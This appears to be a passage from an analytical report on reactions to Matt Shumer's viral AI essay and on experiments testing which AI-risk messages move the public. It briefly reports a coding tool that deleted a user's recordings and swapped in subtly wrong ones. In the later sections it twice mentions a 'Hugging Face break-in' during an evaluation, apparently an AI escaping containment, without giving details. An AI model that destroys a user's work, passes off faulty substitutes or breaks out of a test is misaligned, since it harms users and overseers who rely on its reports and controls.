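Schrittwieser then forecast that AI would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year. Both forecasts came true early on the tests he had used. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's tasks in February 2026. That same month, *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) reported that two slightly older models had already matched experts on GDPval. However, Schrittwieser hadn't said how often the AI would have to succeed, and at 80% success even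 the early Mythos model managed only about three hours.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, doubts that the GDPval results mean much. Human experts agreed with each other's assessments only about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader did worse, at 66%. He concludes that an automated check on professional work might be wrong a third of the time. But experts should often disagree when two pieces of work are about equally good, just as two lawyers can prefer different contracts when both are sound. The low agreement makes it hard to say whether AI or the expert is ahead, but it doesn't mean that a third of AI's work is bad.

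Schrittwieser said much less about effects. He expected 2026 to be a pivotal year for AI's spread through the economy, but neither of his tests measures adoption. A company may, for example, have access to a model as good as its accountants but no safe way to connect it to its financial records.

### Shumer's Monday

Shumer argued mainly from his own work. He described telling an AI what app he wanted, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to a finished product that was "usually perfect", and wrote that his Monday had gone this way. He said people in law, finance, medicine and other fields were about to have the same experience, within one to five years according to the people building AI.

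The longer version contains more evidence. Velikov's summary of *Something Big Is Happening* mentions METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. A partial Chinese translation by the blogger robertyjlai (2026) includes Shumer's list of milestones. AI got 7 × 8 wrong in 2022, passed the bar exam in 2023 and wrote working software in 2024, and by late 2025 some leading engineers had handed over most of their coding. The list shows fast progress, but the milestones have no common unit, so it can't show that the progress is exponential.

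Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, calls the essay "weaponized hype". In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he complains that Shumer offered no data on how often AI writes a complex app without errors, and didn't mention that METR's headline figures allow AI to fail half the time. He also cites another METR study, in which programmers sometimes believed AI had made them much more productive when it had slowed them down. This is his best objection, because Shumer was relying on his impression of his own productivity.

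Marcus quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Anthropic's coding tool perfect at some times and maddening at others. It once deleted the recordings of English sounds she was using in an app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones. But Marcus agrees that something had changed. A friend of his, a skilled programmer, said that he too could now describe a program, walk away and sometimes come back to the right answer. So the dispute is largely over whether this works "usually" or "sometimes". Neither side had measured how often it works, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to check the results.

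Shumer went well beyond his evidence when he told readers that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, but they still failed at more than half of them.

Shumer's explanation of why people miss the change has little to do with exponential growth bias. He thought that many people had tried ChatGPT in 2023 or used only the free version, which he put at more than a year behind the paid one. Such people have the wrong starting point, like the participants in Meikle's first study who hadn't heard what computers could already do. They need to try a current model, and a lesson in compound growth wouldn't help. Schrittwieser's explanation is a little closer to the bias, because he criticised people who see AI make a mistake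 today and conclude that it will never do the task well. Both men may have underestimated the public. In the Pew data that Yam discussed months before Shumer's essay, only about one in five Americans thought people were making too much of AI.

### A virus needs no permission

Many critics objected that AI cannot spread like a virus. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, writes that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to get through regulation, purchasing procedures, liability rules and the inertia of large organisations. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, gives examples of the delay. Morgan Stanley began testing an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and rolled it out in 2023. Electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing. In a 2026 survey of chief executives, 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return.

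AI will also reach some people much sooner than others. Coogan points out in *AI Is Not Covid* that anyone could catch the virus, so it made sense to warn everybody. But he had trouble thinking of any friends who needed to know about coding agents. One friend, a surgeon, might pay less for booking software, but his patients would still want him to operate.

This is a good reply to Shumer's opening, in which the whole world changes in about three weeks, but it contrasts viruses and institutions too sharply. Institutions can act very quickly when they are frightened. In March 2020, governments, schools and employers rearranged daily life, and they probably slowed the virus too. A better contrast is that a virus spreads unless people stop it, while a hospital doesn't use AI until somebody buys it, approves it and accepts responsibility for its mistakes.

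Shumer had conceded some of this in the essay, writing that regulation, liability and inertia would slow adoption in some industries, and that disruption would take time to "ripple through the economy". In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he said AI could already do the work of a junior lawyer but wouldn't argue cases in court for years.

Shumer's critics give dates similar to his. Kahn predicted in a book that AI would massively transform knowledge work by 2029, and he still believes it. Weeks cites OECD estimates of three to five years for financial services and legal research. Both fit within Shumer's range of one to five years. They disagree with him mainly about how complete the change will be. Kahn expects AI to remain an assistant in many jobs where Shumer expects it to take over. Shumer's account of his Monday is poor evidence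 for either view when the work is neither coding nor easy to check by machine.

### An alarm that proved right

February 2020 is a persuasive comparison partly because readers know what followed. A writer who wanted a different lesson could choose SARS, another coronavirus, which health authorities contained in 2003 after about 8,000 cases, or the Y2K bug, which many people feared would cripple computers on 1 January 2000. Little happened that day, partly because programmers had spent years fixing the problem. Quillette (2026) places Shumer's essay in a long history of fear about new technology.

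The comparison can also backfire. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, treats the pandemic as one more panic, so a reader who shares his view will take the analogy as a reason to stay calm. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, make a milder version of this point in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026), writing that people's panicked behaviour wasn't well calibrated even for a real pandemic. Weeks, however, is concerned about readers who regret having ignored the virus. The analogy makes scepticism feel like denial, so they may accept the forecast to avoid being wrong twice.

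*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* recounts the philosopher Will MacAskill's reply to the charge that the early pandemic is a conveniently chosen example. He argues that the people who predicted a pandemic when the virus was still in Wuhan weren't just lucky. They reasoned from exponential growth, while newspapers reassured readers that there were only 300 cases outside China. On this view, the early pandemic is relevant because their method worked, and people can apply the same method to AI.

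The problem with the comparison is that forecasters in 2020 understood the process behind the curve. They knew that infected people infect others and that almost nobody was immune, so they could tell that the virus had billions of people left to reach. AI forecasters don't know what the equivalent of the uninfected population is, or how much of it remains. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the same distinction between understanding a process and merely extending its trend.

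Coogan objects that infections followed a logistic curve, not an exponential one. He is right about the shape, but by his own rough count, a billion people had reported infections by the time the curve flattened. The warnings of February 2020 were right as long as growth continued until it became a disaster, and the same goes for warnings about AI.

Shumer later offered a more modest defence, saying in an interview relayed by Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* that people deserve a warning even if there is only a 20% chance that he is right. That is reasonable, since people insure their houses against much less likely events. But if only one in five warnings like his comes true, most are false alarms, which makes February 2020 an unusual case.

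He had also sounded much surer in the essay, writing that the debate about whether AI was hitting a wall "is over". Rajat Kumar's *Something big is being sold* also accuses him of turning Dario Amodei's cautious warnings into confident predictions. That is only partly fair, because the longer version of the essay keeps Amodei's wording that AI "may be" one or two years away from building its successor autonomously.

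### What the messengers stand to gain

Shumer's company sells an AI writing tool, and he invests in other AI businesses. His essay advises readers to pay $20 a month for an AI subscription and to follow him on X to learn which model is best. *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* (2026) objects that such urgent calls to action suit AI companies' revenue models. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* describes a wider online argument about whether the essay was an advertisement. Marcus adds that Shumer once made apparently exaggerated claims about his own model, and that others could not replicate them.

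The author's record mattered to at least one reader. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Nahman recalls her chest tightening as she read the essay in bed, before she knew about that record. She went on to write a sceptical piece about the essay.

Schrittwieser also has a financial interest, because he works for Anthropic, which needs investors to believe in continued progress, and he was arguing against the idea that AI is a bubble. But he didn't produce the results he cited, and anybody can look them up. OpenAI even published a test on which a competitor's model beat its own. A financial interest is a much better reason to distrust Shumer's account of his Monday, because readers have only his word for it.

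Ignoring everyone with a stake would also mean ignoring most of the people who use the newest models all day, as well as some of the critics. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on scepticism about this kind of AI, and Chilson and Frazier campaign against restrictions and fear that alarming essays will encourage them. Interests also don't always predict opinions. Coogan co-hosts a show whose sponsors include several AI companies, but he told people not to treat AI like COVID-19.

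### Views, coverage and changes of mind

Shumer's essay got 55 million views on X in 24 hours, according to Kahn. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) gives 73 million by Thursday morning, two days after he posted it, but warns that X's figures aren't always reliable. By late June the count had passed 87 million, according to robertyjlai. If these numbers are right, more than four fifths of those views came in the first two days.

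SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equates 72 million views with more than a third of X's users. That treats every view as a different person, but one person can account for several. Many viewers also must have scrolled past the essay or stopped early, since the full text has nearly 5,000 words and takes about twenty minutes to read. There seems to be no comparable count for Schrittwieser's essay.

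The essay also received extensive press coverage. Fortune published it and at least two rebuttals, and Shumer defended himself on television and podcasts. This coverage shows that editors found the essay interesting, but not that readers believed it. Some of its warmest supporters already agreed with it. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, wrote on his blog, ma.tt (2026), that it was the post he had wanted to write and send to friends. Nobody seems to have asked the friends who were sent the essay whether it changed their minds.

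No published study appears to have measured the effect of either essay on belief, concern or behaviour. Existing polls can't establish the effect either. Quinnipiac found more pessimism about AI in March 2026 than in April 2025, but Shumer's essay appeared only in the last few weeks of that period. Chilson and Frazier say that public fear is pushing legislators to clamp down on AI, but they don't show that Shumer's essay contributed.

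Shumer said the reaction was "much more extreme" than he had expected and that he hadn't meant to scare anyone, according to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*. He told CNBC that his "core message" was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. The essay recommends practicing with AI for an hour a day, saving more and being cautious about new debt. Fortune's version doesn't ask readers to support any law, safety measure or limit on AI. Some businesses took the essay the way he intended. Barnes & Thornburg's *Something Big Is Happening*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that companies need better governance to adopt AI quickly.

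The essay departs most from its analogy in its advice. People who took the virus seriously in February 2020 stayed at home, which protected them and slowed the epidemic, whereas following Shumer's advice may protect people's careers but also speeds up the adoption of AI. That protection is temporary, since Shumer says the advantage of being early disappears once everyone catches on, and his request that readers share the essay could make it disappear sooner.

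Whether people followed his advice is therefore a poor guide to whether he persuaded them. Weeks, who calls the pandemic comparison "fundamentally wrong", also tells readers to pay for current models, use them for real work and practise regularly, though for an hour a week instead of an hour a day. Even if subscriptions had jumped in the week after the essay appeared, the new subscribers might have been worried about AI, keen to get ahead of colleagues, or curious.

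## Tests of messages and a public event

Nobody seems to have tested Shumer's essay on readers, but two studies have measured how people respond to other warnings about AI. Their results seem to conflict on whether a warning about extinction can work. In a test of short messages, Americans found extinction less motivating than jobs, children or any other subject tested. At a book talk at Harvard University, people who already thought extinction fairly likely thought it even more likely an hour later.

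### Eighteen short messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which AI risks would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI risks. Their co-authors work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

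On 20 and 21 October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects), inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. One mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. This forces people to choose, since many would otherwise rate every message highly. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

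The message about jobs came first and the one about children second. The message about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people were more likely to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk had the lowest average score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it did worst in every group.

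The ranking only compares the messages with each other. Each question raises one message's score and lowers another's, so the scores balance out whether all 18 messages would lead people to a petition or none would. Participants also only predicted which messages would move them, and people may be poor at such predictions.

With three messages per theme, a single badly worded one can also pull down the theme's average. The therapist message did this for mental health, where the other two messages averaged zero. The result for children is more reliable because its three messages did about equally well. The result for jobs calls for caution because people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a lot about losing work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of it as a political matter.

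The paper gives three reasons why warnings about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues cite earlier research for exponential growth bias but did not ask participants to estimate the growth of anything, so the low score for existential risk is not evidence that the bias caused it. They acknowledge that they are inferring how such psychological theories apply to AI.

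Fear of death doesn't explain the ranking very well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and the focus groups linked the danger to children with the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots. Personal connection explains it better, because nearly everyone has a job, wants one or knows a child.

Trippenbach and colleagues also name two groups as especially receptive. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are well-educated, politically active and keen users of AI who worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are more affluent and slightly older, and worry more about society and future generations than about themselves. Both groups come from a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). The researchers extrapolate from it that the groups number 20.2 million and 31.2 million people respectively.

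The researchers singled out these groups partly because their members already worried about AI or took part in civic life, so it is no surprise that they look receptive. The message test did not check whether these groups responded more than other people. The urbanites are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. They like AI and expect a lot from it, but they also worry about it.

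### A petition in Britain

A British trial came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a tech founder, environmental harm scored 100 on the Lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

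Messages about extinction therefore did badly in two countries under two methods. The best subject was less consistent. Jobs did best in the United States but only moderately well in Britain, and the environment, which did best in Britain, wasn't among the American themes.

The index also gives little indication of how large the differences were. A score of 14 against 100 could mean that far fewer people signed after reading about extinction, or only slightly fewer. The Lab planned eight groups in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups in the share who signed could easily be chance.

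The harm that frightens people most may not be the one that gets them to act. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that, in research by the same Lab, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In the petition trial, however, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. It is easier to be angry about a data centre, which has an owner and a planning hearing, than about a danger with no obvious culprit.

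The founder's essay reports the same pattern outside experiments. About 300 people joined a London march by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But the two numbers aren't comparable, because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition.

It is also unclear whether years of warnings about extinction have failed to worry the public. The essay, citing the Seismic Foundation, reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Foundation, describe the same concern as steady at around 60%, citing the Foundation's survey among others. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose during 2025.

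### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard event took place on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. For example, he asked whether AI trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

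In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 answered the one after. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across both surveys, or about half the audience.

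The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

People who said they had known less about the subject moved more.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
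|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of the experts changed their answers. The overall pattern is stronger, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a lot of new arguments might decide that she hadn't known much before, and would then count as a newcomer partly because the talk had impressed her.

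The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 59% of Americans in Rethink Priorities' survey and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend a talk about human extinction are probably already inclined to take the risk seriously.

The study had no control group. The event probably caused most of the shift, since little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. But a control group that heard a talk on another subject could have shown how much of the shift came from the arguments, and how much came from answering the same question twice in a room with a speaker who hoped for a high number. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to please the speaker but don't remove it.

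Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Some may have left because they were unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise for everyone who took the first survey was about 4.4 percentage points instead of 6.4. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the rise may not have lasted.

### Why both results can be right

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, while Kestin and Soares asked what people believed. A person can leave a lecture hall convinced that extinction is 70% likely and do nothing about it because she can't think of anything useful to do. In the Harvard survey, the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But agreeing with a statement requires no action, and the survey didn't ask anyone to sign or join anything.

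The Harvard study also looked at only one topic, while the other study compared different topics. An hour about job losses might have moved the Harvard audience just as much or led more of them to act.

The largest experiment on the question fits both results. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to the founder's essay, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Hoes, as quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, adds that people consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Warnings about extinction can therefore change what people believe without changing which threats they put first.

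Length probably matters too. A single sentence leaves no room to explain why a machine would harm anyone, and many of the people who rejected the CAIS statement had doubts about this. At the Harvard event, they could have raised those doubts with the speaker.

Two experiments on media coverage suggest that longer texts have more effect. In the older one, support for developing AI was 55% among people who read a sentence claiming that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, and 58% among those who read no such claim. In the other, from May 2024, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how much the average answers of each article's readers differed from the control group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

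| Answer | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |

The article on risks had two to three times the effect of the article on benefits. It changed people's views of AI more than their views of regulation, as in the experiments where warnings about automation raised worry but not support for policies.

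These comparisons with the control group may be somewhat biased. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group read no article, so the remaining participants in the other two groups may have been more attentive. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem, and their support for developing AI still differs by 0.91 points. The experiment can't show which arguments worked, because each article combined several. The article on risks also covered dangers such as errors and surveillance, so its effect doesn't show that a longer text about extinction would be as effective.

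*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* provides some evidence from a study of 1,794 people, in which every story about an AI disaster raised concern, and stories with an identifiable victim raised it more. The therapist message failed even though it also told a story. But that story was one sentence long, and its readers had to say which message would make them act.

The weakest evidence comes from a 100-person pilot reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, by the advocate Noah Wilson. Participants read explanations of catastrophic AI risks for about three minutes, and 79% then reported that they were more concerned. Wilson concludes that short lessons can be very effective, but he relied on participants' own reports of how much their concern had changed, and some may have said they were more concerned to be polite.

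### Messages about growth

None of this shows whether people would worry more about AI if they understood its growth better. Trippenbach and colleagues think exponential growth bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of very rapid AI progress, feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. If so, explaining the growth should make people take such scenarios more seriously.

A campaigner could adapt the step-by-step exercise from the pandemic experiments, starting from the early Mythos model's 80% time horizon of about three hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it rises to 6, 12, 24 and then 48 hours in 16 months. Someone who assumes it grows by three hours every four months would expect it to take five years to reach 48 hours.

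This exercise would correct readers' arithmetic, but they could still come away pleased, since a longer time horizon might mean a cheaper app. The message would also have to cover what such an AI could do to people and the possibility that the doubling might slow down.

An experiment could separate these parts by giving one group the exercise, a second group a text about a harm, a third group both, and a fourth neither. Researchers would then ask everyone when they expect advanced AI, how much they worry about it and whether they will sign a petition. With 600 people in each group, the experiment would need 2,400 participants, about a thousand fewer than the British trial. If exponential growth bias keeps people calm, those who do the exercise should expect advanced AI sooner and worry more about it, at least when they also read about the harm. If they expect it sooner but don't worry more,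 campaigners should spend their time on something other than the exercise.

### What campaigners can use

Some advice on AI comes from research on other subjects. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, compared 17 ways of motivating 7,624 people. Stressing social relevance, or why the subject matters to people around you, worked best for getting people to share news articles. This might carry over to AI because sharing an article about it is a similar act, but climate change has a longer political history and more familiar remedies.

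Other advice comes from focus groups and panels whose members rate a message continuously as they hear it. Engagious's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports such tests with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The recommended message starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face break-in and ends with future catastrophes. Engagious found that it worked for both sexes and both political camps. In a similar British test, reported in *UK Compass*, the strongest messages named who is responsible and what should be done.

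Stressing that a danger is close has had mixed results. In a 2023 experiment, people saw more risk in AI when they read that its effects were near rather than distant, and in the British petition trial, harms happening now moved people to act. But Menon and Zhang found that nearer dates made little difference. The results may differ because people react to harm they can already see but not to a forecast of harm in two years.

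| Advice | Status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for action on nearer harms | Tested on AI | The best harm differs between studies |
| Explain extinction at length to interested people | Tested on AI | One event, no control group |
| Give the danger an identifiable victim | Tested on AI | Raises concern, but perhaps not action |
| Stress that the danger is close | Tested on AI | Results conflict |
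| Start with nearer harms and end with catastrophe | Tested on AI in focus groups | Another order might work as well |
| Stress why it matters to people around you | Tested on climate change | May not carry over to AI |
| Let people count the doublings | Tested on COVID-19 | Higher forecasts of AI may not cause worry |
| Use support for action on nearer harms to win rules against catastrophe | Untested | The two may need different policies |

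### Support for which policies?

A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about jobs may win support for policies that don't address her fear. People worried about jobs may want retraining or limits on automation, and parents may want age checks on chatbots. Neighbours of a planned data centre want it built somewhere else. These measures would do little to stop a company from building an AI it can't control.

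Trippenbach and colleagues answer that policies adopted in response to one harm can help address others. Public anger over a suicide linked to a chatbot could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. The founder's essay gives a precedent. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father's campaign about harmful content on Instagram helped bring about the Online Safety Act, and ministers have since extended that law to new offences.

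This is plausible for some policies. Auditors who already have access to a company's models can look for more than one danger. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a law requiring tests before release would not have prevented it unless the law also said how to contain an AI during a test.

Both sources acknowledge that spillover may not happen. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at parental controls or symbolic bans, which calm the public without giving regulators lasting power. They also warn that campaigns could provoke industry into dismissing the subject as a moral panic. The essay says its least proven claim is that the two sets of policies overlap. It also warns that AI could become one party's cause, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes it harder to mobilise people.

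Talking about extinction doesn't guarantee support for the right policy either, since someone who fears it might want a pause, a treaty, or a faster national programme to build advanced AI before a rival does. But the message has had some success with smaller audiences. According to the essay, the campaign group ControlAI used the risk of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Politicians, like the Harvard audience, can be given a long explanation, and they can also propose laws.

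Researchers could test part of the spillover argument by taking people who respond to a message about children or jobs and asking them which specific laws they would support, and whether they would still care once the nearer problem was solved. The British petition called for AI regulation in general, so a signature from someone worried about water use counted the same as one from someone worried about extinction.
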